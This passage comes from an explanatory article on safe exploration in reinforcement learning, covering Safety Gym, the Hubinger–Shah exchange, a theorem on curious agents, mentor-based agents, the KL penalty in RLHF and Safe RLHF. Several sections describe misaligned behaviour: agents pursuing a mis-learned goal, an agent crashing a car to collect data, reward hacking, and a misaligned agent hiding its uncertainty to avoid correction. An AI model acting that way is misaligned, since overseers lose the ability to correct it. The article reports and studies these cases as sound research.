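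The comparison had weaknesses. Ray and colleagues ran each algorithm only three times per environment and chose its settings by hand. They also left out a component of the original CPO that predicted when the robot was about to enter an unsafe state. That omission probably does not explain the whole result, because CPO had nearly satisfied its limits without the component in the earlier, simpler tasks. Ray and colleagues blamed errors in CPO's approximations. Milosevic and colleagues give a more detailed explanation. CPO relies on noisy estimates of cost, and its constraint only affects an update when the policy is already close to the limit, where a small error is enough to push it over.

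### Learning about hazards by hitting them

In its announcement, OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that learns how not to crash without ever having crashed. The algorithms it tested could not do this. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. At a cost rate of exactly 0.025, a Point robot would have

10,000,000 × 0.025 = 250,000 unsafe steps

during training, and Doggo would have 2.5 million. A training run could therefore meet Ray and colleagues' target for safe exploration and still be unthinkable on a real robot, let alone one working among people.

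The cause is that these algorithms are model-free, which means that they adjust the policy directly from experience and do not build a model to predict what an action will do. The agent therefore learns about a pillar only after hitting one, whether the collision counts as a cost or as a penalty in the reward. Ray and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that standard model-free methods that keep no store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". One reason is that agents forget what they have learned, as Saunders and colleagues observed in Pong.

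Lagrangian methods may earn some of their reward by violating constraints. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) reports that these methods often break their constraints during training, which lets the agent explore more and learn better-performing behaviour.

Ray and colleagues thought that agents with a memory or a predictive model were especially promising. Saunders and colleagues had earlier made a similar suggestion, comparing such an agent to a chemist who knows to avoid a substance even if nobody has ever been exposed to it. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: A Generalized Formulation and Algorithms* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) later supported the general idea. Its method combines an ordinary RL algorithm with estimates of its own uncertainty and penalises the agent before it can break a constraint. The paper reports no violations on a gridworld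 or on Safety Gym tasks, even during training. The safety guarantee holds with high probability and under certain assumptions, and it requires an agent that can detect when it has too little information to act safely.

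## The dispute over whether it matters for advanced AI, 2018 to 2021

When OpenAI released Safety Gym in late 2019, a central concern in AI safety was alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its users intend. Accidents during exploration looked less serious because they seemed to come from inexperience, which an agent outgrows, whereas a misaligned agent might do more harm as it became more capable. Researchers began to argue about whether safe exploration would be a problem for advanced AI, though they did not all mean the same thing by the term.

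### Constraints and the alignment problem

In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues answered critics' objection that constrained RL only moves the alignment problem from the reward into the costs. A designer can get the cost functions wrong as well as the reward. Suppose a warehouse robot has a cost for touching people but none for blocking a fire exit. It will keep its contacts within the limit and park in front of the exit whenever that saves time.

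Many alignment researchers wanted agents to learn their objectives from human data, such as people's choices between pairs of behaviours. They hoped this would replace hand-written safety rules, which leave out some kinds of harm and can accidentally encourage others.

Ray and colleagues replied that the two approaches are compatible, because any technique that learns a reward from people can also learn a cost. They conjectured that an agent would need less data if its instructions already came divided into "do"s and "don't"s, since the learning algorithm would have fewer possibilities to search. They also conjectured that prohibitions would transfer between tasks better than rewards. A reward for assembling widgets is little help in teaching an agent to assemble doodads, but a cost for striking a person applies to both jobs.

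They tested neither conjecture. The conjecture about transfer is plausible for a robot that moves between similar jobs, but some prohibitions depend on the job. A physiotherapy robot has to press on people, and a rescue robot may have to knock someone out of the way of a falling beam. Learning a cost function from people also requires examples of violations, and the Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained on Pong needed 120 attempted catastrophes.

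About three weeks after Safety Gym, DeepMind (2019) announced a method that gets such examples without accidents by asking people to judge hypothetical behaviour. In one test, the agent starts in the lower left corner of a map during training, and afterwards in the upper right corner, close to a trap. An agent that learns only from its own movements is unlikely to discover the trap in training, because it finds the goal at once and stops exploring. A person who sees an imagined path through the far corner can mark it as bad. In 2016, Christiano had suggested judging invented records for much the same reason.

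The critics were right that constraints do not tell a designer what to prohibit, but that objection has little to do with exploration. Even with a perfect cost function, whether written by hand or learned from people, the Safety Gym robots would have had to collide with things to learn about collisions.

### Two kinds of exploration

Evan Hubinger, who had co-written a 2019 paper on trained models that develop goals of their own, questioned the idea of safe exploration in an online exchange from December 2019 to January 2020. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Berkeley, and Alex Ray, a co-creator of Safety Gym, also took part.

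Shah distinguished two activities that Hubinger's first post had conflated. In *across-episode exploration*, the training algorithm varies the agent's behaviour from run to run to find out what earns reward, for example through random moves or exploration bonuses. In *within-episode exploration*, the policy itself gathers information during a run because it can use that information before the run ends. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota. The health of a monster called Roshan varied between training games, so the program learned to go and check it.

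A small calculation shows why designers have to add the first kind. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and a familiar lever earns 1 point per step. A second lever has a 10% chance of earning 2 points per step. Otherwise it earns nothing, and the agent goes back to the first. Trying the second lever at the start has an expected total of

0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 99 = 109.1,

compared with 100 for ignoring it, so a good policy tries it without any encouragement. If the episode lasts only five steps, the expected total is

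0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6,

compared with 5, and a good policy leaves the lever alone. But a designer who plans to run a thousand more of these short episodes would gladly give up 0.4 points to find out, since a working lever would add 5 points to each of them. The designer therefore adds random moves or a bonus, and the agent does things that are bad for the current episode. If the second lever can also start a fire, the same incentive leads the agent to pull it.

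Hubinger had argued that random exploration is fairly easy to make safe on average, because it only requires a policy that is safe without its random moves and an environment where those moves do little harm. The second condition is demanding, and Sutton and Barto's cliff example did not meet it. Hubinger was more concerned about newer methods in which a neural network learns how to explore, because they leave no separate, safe policy to fall back on. Shah objected that a human-designed algorithm still provides the exploration across episodes in those methods. Hubinger accepted the distinction between exploration across episodes and within them, but said he had mainly been thinking of systems that learn while in use, where the two are harder to separate.

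### Accidents by the agent's own standards

Shah had said that machine learning researchers use "safe exploration" to mean that the agent doesn't make a mistake even by accident. Hubinger asked from whose point of view it would be an accident. For the engineer running the training, any unintended failure is an accident, and that covers most of AI safety. If an accident is anything that scores badly in training, then safe exploration is just the general problem of behaving well in new situations. He thought it made most sense to define an accident from the model's point of view, as a failure that the model did not intend and would not endorse afterwards.

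A model that avoids accidents in this last sense is simply good at achieving its goals. Hubinger concluded that avoiding such accidents was a capabilities problem, one that developers have to solve anyway to make a powerful system. He still valued the existing research, but thought "improving across-episode exploration" described it better. Such work matters most when an agent learns in the real world and might, for instance, crash a car to get more data about crashes.

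Shah replied that he had been reporting how the field used the term, not recommending that usage, and that safety researchers should avoid giving an established term a second meaning. He agreed that the usual definition makes little sense for powerful AI, because it takes the viewpoint of an engineer outside the system. It worked well for the systems of the time. Engineers who wanted to train a self-driving car without a single collision could use what they knew about roads to guide the training. When Shah asked for a case that fitted one definition and not the other, Hubinger could not offer one, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear meaning.

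If an agent crashes a car to collect data because it judges the data to be worth the wreck, the crash is an accident by the engineer's standards but not by the agent's. The capabilities argument therefore applies only to harm that the agent counts as a loss. An agent might become excellent at protecting its own sensors and remain indifferent to pedestrians. Hubinger would reasonably call that indifference a failure of alignment, but the engineer still has to prevent injuries during training.

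Another difficulty is that much of the harm comes before the agent is capable enough to avoid it, as it did for the island robots in DeepMind's gridworlds.

Ray linked safety to learning efficiency. He repeated a joke that, with current methods, an agent learns not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. An agent that needed only ten collisions would be both more capable and safer, so he thought that for the time being most gains in efficiency were probably gains in safety as well. He thought designers might later have to choose between learning quickly about safety and learning quickly about everything else. He also expected the line between accidents and acceptable behaviour to blur. A robot arm should not crash into the table, but some ordinary movements wear out its joints faster than others.

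Ray predicted, without much confidence, that episodes would eventually disappear. People learn without them, and if advanced agents did too, the two kinds of exploration would merge. Hubinger agreed, but Shah thought that, with or without episodes, it would matter whether the training process rewards a given piece of exploration. Without episodes, an agent would have its own incentive to be careful, since it could lose all its later reward in a crash. But nothing would reset its environment, so its first serious mistake might be permanent.

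### Exploring what the goal is

Hubinger's larger worry was that good exploration could make a misaligned agent more dangerous. He imagined an agent that learns to solve small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end. The designer then puts it in a larger maze where the arrow is not at the end. The agent might get lost, or it might find the end as intended. The worrying outcome is that it navigates the maze expertly but goes to the arrow, because it has learned the goal of reaching the arrow.

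*Capability exploration* helps an agent pursue the goal it already has, for example by mapping the corridors of the larger maze. *Objective exploration* would help it discover that its goal is wrong, for example by visiting both the arrow and the end of the maze to learn which one its designer meant. An agent has an incentive to do only capability exploration, and doing it better would get the maze agent to the wrong place sooner.

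Shah answered that an agent will explore its objective if it is uncertain about it. Suppose success is worth 50 points and asking the designer loses 1 point. An agent that is 90% sure of the arrow can expect 45 points by going straight there and 49 by asking first. An agent that is completely sure expects 50 without asking, so it never asks. Hubinger accepted the principle but did not think anyone knew how to build an agent with the right uncertainty, or how to check that an agent had it. Objective exploration also needs somebody to provide an answer, because an agent that visits both places learns nothing unless it receives a reward or a correction at one of them.

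This is an alignment problem, which better navigation cannot solve. It also gave "safe exploration" another meaning, far removed from preventing damage to physical machines such as rotors and turbines.

### A theorem about agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argued mathematically that greater capability would not remove the danger. They considered agents in environments that never reset and need not be MDPs. These environments can follow any rule, including a random one, as long as a computer could calculate its probabilities.

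Their theorem concerns a standard of success that Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, had defined. Let V be the agent's expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the most that any policy could expect from the same position. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

V* − V → 0 as time passes, with probability 1.

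The weak version only requires the average gap to vanish. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, from 2019, introduced Inq, an agent that meets the strong standard. That standard is lenient in one respect, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent at the bottom of a pit therefore passes if no policy could do better from there.

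Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, they prove that for any event E, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause E or lose access to it. An agent loses access to an event when it no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability, however small. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated. For example, an autopilot that could no longer crash its plane under any circumstances would have lost most of its control over the plane.

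The proof starts from what Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose that the agent has tried some plan ten times in a recurring situation and never tries it again. Now imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh attempt and then pays the maximum reward for ever. The agent's experience fits both environments equally well. In the second, it would be passing up a perfect future again and again, so the gap between V and V* would never close. But the definition requires the gap to close in every computable environment, including this one. The agent therefore has to make an eleventh attempt and, by the same reasoning, a twelfth. (The assumption about heaven ensures that the real environment always leaves something better to hope for.)

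If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, the chance is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000. Because the number of attempts has no limit, the chance approaches zero.

The theorem concerns the infinite future and gives no timetable, so an agent could space its attempts far enough apart to survive for longer than anyone cares about. The theorem also applies only to agents that meet the standard, and a sensible agent might not try to meet it. One of the three researchers, for example, wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity, but he never tried it.

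Cohen and colleagues argued that their result showed "the safe exploration problem is fundamental and won't go away so easily". If the result had applied only to simple Markov decision processes, they wrote, one could have expected the problem to disappear as AI advanced, as self-driving car crashes might. But their proof places no limit on how intelligent the agent is.

### What a capable agent would still not know

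An agent can be very capable without being asymptotically optimal. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, may stop exploring when it decides that the risk is no longer worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that chooses between a safe action worth 0.5 per step and an uncertain one. The uncertain action may pay 1 per step from some unknown date onward, but before that date it pays nothing. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come and a 25% chance that it has already arrived. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has a value of

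0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which beats 0.5. If the agent tries again at step 100 and fails, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never pay. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops.

A failed attempt in this example loses the agent one step's reward. Suppose instead that failure destroys the agent, and that the agent gives the action a 60% chance of yielding a reward of 1 per step forever and a 40% chance of destroying it. Trying has an expected reward of 0.6 per step, more than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent tries. If its probabilities are accurate, four in ten such agents destroy themselves even though they reasoned correctly. Under Hubinger's preferred definition, none of these failures is an accident, though the agents' owners would say they are.

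*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) isolates the difficulty in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to 0 for ever, and nothing indicates which is which. More computing power or a better learning algorithm would not help the agent choose, because it lacks a fact about the world.

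In real choices, an agent usually has some evidence about the risks, and a more capable agent makes better use of it, as in Amodei and colleagues' example of the book on tigers. The capabilities argument is therefore convincing for accidents that the agent could have predicted from what it already knew, such as many of the collisions in Safety Gym. It fails when the outcome depends on facts that nobody can infer beforehand, such as how a particular patient will react to a new drug. The agent then has to avoid the action, take the risk, or get the information from someone else.

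### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues favoured having a person or some other trusted entity do the exploring and pass the information to the agent. In a post about the research, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen wrote, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." When a reader asked why he did not simply recommend agents like AIXI, he replied that such an agent could receive the guidance.

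Their proposed agent, Mentee, never experiments on its own initiative. At each step it either does what it currently believes will earn the most or lets a mentor choose:

policy = β × (mentor's policy) + (1 − β) × (Mentee's best guess).

The probability of deferring, β, is higher when Mentee expects to learn more from watching the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that β falls to zero over time and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Both results depend on the amount to learn being finite. For example, an agent choosing among 1,024 equally likely hypotheses lacks 10 bits of information, so it has nothing left to learn after ten one-bit lessons.

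They tested a version of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into one received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor, Inq, and two other agents that explore by themselves, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. Inq and the other two agents explored until they fell into a trap.

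Saunders and colleagues had used a person to block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking when the person can recognise danger, since it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But a mentor may avoid a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions without noticing that it is dangerous, and would then fail to block an agent that began it. Mentee's exploration is safer in such cases. It can still enter a trap when it follows its own best guess, and Cohen and colleagues say they do not guarantee its safety overall.

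Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already analysed an agent that occasionally hands a decision to an adviser. The agent can approach the best possible performance even with a mediocre adviser, provided the adviser never falls into a trap and has some chance of taking the best action in every state. The analysis covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, so in principle the agent could get advice on every state it will meet.

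In *When to Ask for Help*, the robotics researchers Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tried a more modest form of help. They trained simulated robots to recognise states they cannot get out of alone, such as when an arm has pushed an object off a table. The robot learns to avoid these states and calls for someone if it enters one anyway, so nobody has to watch it all the time. But it still has to get stuck to learn to recognise them, which is tolerable if it drops an object but not if it crashes a helicopter.

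### When to ask

An agent that asks for help with everything is safe but useless, so later work concentrated on when it should ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff of each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every step.

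Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero. This is much stricter than the usual standard in learning theory, which only requires the *average* shortfall per step to approach zero. An algorithm that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million can meet the usual standard because its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but if each mistake is a fatal crash, the total number of fatal crashes has still risen tenfold.

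They first show that this is impossible in general. Even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause one in the worst case. It becomes possible if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The agent also needs a way to apply advice from one situation to another. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's choice there. Plaut and colleagues assume that

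|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.2 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02. The agent can therefore act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. The weakness is that the measure of distance has to reflect what matters for driving rather than how the scene looks, since a red traffic light and a green one differ by only a few pixels. SafeMDP made a similar assumption about slopes on Mars and had a similar weakness.

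The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with irreversible mistakes, no resets and infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero. They compare the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, whereas Mentee's guarantee compares them from whatever state Mentee has reached, so a Mentee that had fallen into a pit would still satisfy it.

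The guarantee takes effect very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, cutting the bound on the average shortfall per step tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1 and 10²² times as many when n is 10. The proof shows that safe learning of this kind is possible, but the guarantee would take too long to be useful on a real robot.

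Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes an experiment much like Hubinger's maze. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trains on levels where a coin is always at the right-hand end, and learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent still jumps over obstacles skilfully but runs past the coin to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his collaborators gave the agent the option of handing control to a mentor. Two simple methods worked best: asking when the agent had no clear favourite among its actions, and asking at random with a fixed probability at every step. Some more elaborate techniques for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

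Plaut calls the success moderate at best. Asking at random on every step works because an agent still wandering after a while has probably missed the coin, and because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the request might come too late. The experiment supports Hubinger's doubt about Shah's answer, since an agent that should have been uncertain about its goal often showed no detectable sign of uncertainty.

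Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent might also hide its uncertainty to avoid correction, and presents asking for help as part of training an agent to be aligned, not as a way to catch one already working against its supervisors.

Plaut's group tried letting language model agents quit instead of asking for help. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools, and told each model to quit if it could not rule out bad consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The group did not test telling the models to behave safely without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

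Plaut and a co-author have proved that an agent can learn without a mentor if it can always switch to a safe fallback that earns no reward. The agent starts with situations close to those it trained on and avoids very unfamiliar ones, even though some would have been fine. The proof assumes that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar and that each situation arises independently of the last, which is rarely true when an agent's actions change its surroundings. It also assumes that the fallback is safe everywhere, much as Hans and colleagues relied on a backup controller to rescue their gas turbine in 2008.

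## What exploration became when language models were trained, 2019 to 2026

Unlike the agents in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which learn by acting in a world that never resets, a language model picks up most of its abilities without acting. This happens in the first stage of training, called pretraining, when a computer adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a huge, fixed body of text. The model's predictions don't affect the text, and a wrong one changes only numbers inside the model. Because the model never chooses an action to see what will happen, pretraining involves no exploration to make safe.

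RL comes afterwards, and its best-known form for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Amodei and Christiano, applied it to GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters.

### Sampling answers and throwing them away

One of their tasks was to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful style. The procedure had three steps:

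1. The model writes four continuations of each passage, and a paid worker picks the best.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any continuation a score.
3. The language model writes many more continuations. The reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The exploration happens in step 3. In RL terms, each passage is a state, each continuation is an action, and the episode ends when the text is complete. A robot's action affects the world before anyone can score it, but here the computer scores the text, updates the model and discards the text. If the text contains an insult or a dangerous instruction, the update makes it less likely to recur, and no reader sees it.

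Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million episodes per training run, but 5,000 human comparisons were enough for the style tasks. In one version, people compared only texts written by the original model, so if 1% of the texts in step 3 had been offensive, the run would have produced 20,000 of them without anyone having to read one, whereas a robot would not have lasted through 20,000 harmful actions.

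The model also explores differently from an epsilon-greedy agent. It samples tokens from its own probabilities, so most of what it tries is already plausible English. A token drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would nearly always be nonsense.

While reorganising the project's code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which led to about the worst exploration possible. The workers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished. A helicopter with the same bug would have crashed on its first flights, but the researchers could fix the code and start again. They still suggested an emergency stop that any worker could use, like the cord that halts a Toyota production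 line.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a language model is trained only to maximise reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This is true even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. Researchers had already seen milder versions of this problem, such as repetitive or clumsy output, in translation, summarisation and dialogue.

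RLHF therefore includes a penalty for departing from the starting model. For an output y to a prompt x, Ziegler and colleagues used the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the current model's probability of writing y, ρ(y|x) is the starting model's, and β is the penalty weight. If training has made an output ten times as likely and β is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15. The average of the log ratio over the current model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training thus maximises

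E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, ρ).

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the derivation. For each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The maximum is therefore at π = π*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as tilting the starting model towards high reward, and treats the formula as an idealised calculation.

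Suppose that β is 0.5 and that one output scores 2 points more than every alternative. Its probability relative to the others grows by a factor of

exp(2 / 0.5) = e⁴ ≈ 55.

If the highest-scoring output had a probability of one in a million before training, it has a probability of about one in 18,000 afterwards, which is still rare. Normalisation barely changes this figure, because the output is still a tiny part of the total. An advantage of 2 is substantial, because Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards for the original model's outputs to have a standard deviation of 1.

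The protection depends heavily on β. With β at 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the same output ends up with 99.8% of the probability. Even with β at 0.5, an advantage of about 7 would raise the output's probability to one half. A large enough reward model error on some strange text can therefore overcome the penalty.

In practice, training may stop well short of the result the formula gives. If a type of output starts with a probability of one in a million, then at that rate it appears about twice in 2 million samples, which gives the algorithm very little to reinforce.

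Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty: to keep the outputs varied, to keep the model where the reward model's scores are valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic. They did not list preventing harm during training as a purpose.

Korbak and colleagues drew the more radical conclusion that RL is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. The formula for π* has the same form as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. They also noted that some methods fit a target distribution without RL and get comparable results, whereas RL without the penalty degenerates. On this view, fine-tuning approximates a distribution that the starting model and the reward already determine, and trial and error is only one way to do it. Their argument assumes that each text is complete in itself and doesn't lead to a later state. That assumption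 is reasonable for a chatbot's single reply but not for a model that acts through tools.

### Loosening the penalty for reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have used RL on a large scale to train reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Several training methods published in 2025 and 2026 weaken or drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, omitted it on the grounds that a reasoning model moves far from its starting point anyway. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and −1 for a wrong one.

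DAPO also relaxed the limit that PPO and similar algorithms place on how much a token's probability can usefully change in one update, typically 20%. This limit does not restrict increases for a token with a probability of 0.9, whose ceiling would be 1.08, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. DAPO raised the limit on increases to 28%. At the maximum rate, a token then needs 16 updates instead of 22 to get from 0.01 to 0.5. With this and several other changes, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 30% to 50%.

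Mistral AI, a French developer, removed the penalty from its reasoning model *Magistral* (2025), partly because storing and running a second copy of the starting model takes computing power. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because the penalty "limits the exploration needed to find new reasoning strategies". *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the best argument for leaving it out. A learned reward model is reliable only for texts like those it has seen, so the policy has to stay near them, but a program that checks the answer to a sum doesn't have this limitation.

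The penalty remained in use, however, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls it "ubiquitous" in RL for language models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single RL stage. It kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, and found that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none. *APO* (2025) tested removing the penalty from the training of a model that handles images as well as text. Without it, the model did better on a reasoning benchmark at most points in training but worse on general benchmarks, apparently because it was forgetting what it had known.

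Other researchers keep the penalty but change the reference model it measures from. *ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model found so far instead of the original one, and describes this as normal for long training runs. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the reference model from time to time works better in RLHF than reducing β. But repeated resets can let the model move far from the original. In the example with β at 0.5, three rounds with the same rewards each multiply the output's relative probability by about 55, or about 163,000 in total, which raises its probability from one in a million to 14%.

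Researchers discuss these changes in terms of test scores and stable training, and many want more exploration. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, observe that RL mostly refines behaviour that the pretrained model already produces. Their method has the model write a short strategy before each action and adds extra randomness only to the strategy. They left out DAPO's looser limit, which had made results worse in all their tests. The starting model solved 69% of a set of coding problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best competing RL method had a success rate of 64%, and theirs had 73%. They worked with coding exercises, simulated apps and a simulated household, where failed attempts did no damage.

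### How this compares with the routes of 2016

Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an agent could start from a demonstrated policy and stay close to it. RLHF fits that description quite well, with the pretraining data serving as a vast set of demonstrations. Its penalty for moving away from the starting policy also resembles their bounded exploration, which kept the agent inside a region where any harm would be tolerable.

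Abbeel and Ng's pilot, however, was trying to fly the helicopter well. The people whose writing is in a pretraining set were not showing an assistant how to behave, and some of them were writing abuse or explaining how to commit fraud. A model that imitates them starts out with their faults. The text also seldom records what happened to people who followed its advice.

The likeness to bounded exploration is weaker still because the penalty measures changes in probability, not harm. A model can repeat a harmful answer that the starting model often gave without being penalised, yet be penalised heavily for answering in a harmless but novel way. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the starting model gives bad outputs any probability, so does the optimal policy, and a model that produces fewer of them than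 that policy gets a lower penalised reward. Ziegler and colleagues' bug is a practical example. A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the penalty still worked and kept the obscene text fluent.

The computer discarded the samples during training, which protected people from them. This is closest to the 2016 route of learning in simulation, but it avoids the usual weakness that the simulation differs from the real thing, as a simulated helicopter does from a real one. A sentence written in training is the same sentence a user would see. The simulated reader is still inaccurate, because a reward model predicts which text a person would prefer, and that may be a poor guide to what the person would do with it.

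### Constrained RL with harmful text as the cost

Four years after Safety Gym, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought constrained RL to language models. Paid workers compared answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The first set of judgements trained a reward model R, and the second trained a cost model C, which gives harmful answers positive values and harmless ones negative values. Ideally, the language model would

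maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y.

RL cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

E[C(y, x)] ≤ c.

Safe RLHF set c, the limit on the average cost of the model's answers, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, and used the Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty for exceeding it. As with robots, a limit on the average allows rare but severe harm. Here harmless answers can even offset harmful ones, because their costs are negative. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 average −3, which meets the limit.

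Dai and colleagues' starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation questions, many of which they had chosen to provoke such answers. After three rounds this fell to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. They also tried seven fixed penalties. Very small and very large penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and those in between still did worse than the adjustable penalty. Workers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (62%). This lends some support to Ray and colleagues' idea of dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s, although it measures agreement between people, not how much data a model needs.

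Safe RLHF uses nearly the same mathematics as Safety Gym, but the cost has a different meaning. In Safety Gym, it represented a robot's contact with a hazard, and Ray and colleagues counted it over all of training. In Safe RLHF, the cost estimates how harmful a text would be if somebody read it. The limit applies to the model's outputs, and Dai and colleagues assess the method by the answers the model gives after each round. They plot the average cost during the first round, but only to show how the Lagrange multiplier responds to it.

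Dai and colleagues also sought harmful outputs. They chose Alpaca-7B partly because it could give both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find questions that still produced harmful answers, and added those questions to the training set. Saunders and colleagues had faced a trade-off because their Blocker needed examples of catastrophes, which a careful agent would rarely provide. For Dai and colleagues, harmful answers were useful data, and a model that produced many of them in training could become safer as a result. Their algorithm came from research on safe exploration, but minimising harm during learning was no longer a goal.

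Later work has mostly tried to strengthen the constraint on the finished model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will satisfy its constraint, and proposes a version that guarantees this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates an answer.

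### Readers, workers and live users

Chat systems could still do harm, mainly after training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) notes that any harm from a chatbot "must be mediated by the user", because the model only writes and somebody else has to act. This safeguard depends on the user recognizing a bad answer, and a patient who is given a confident but wrong drug dose may not recognize it.

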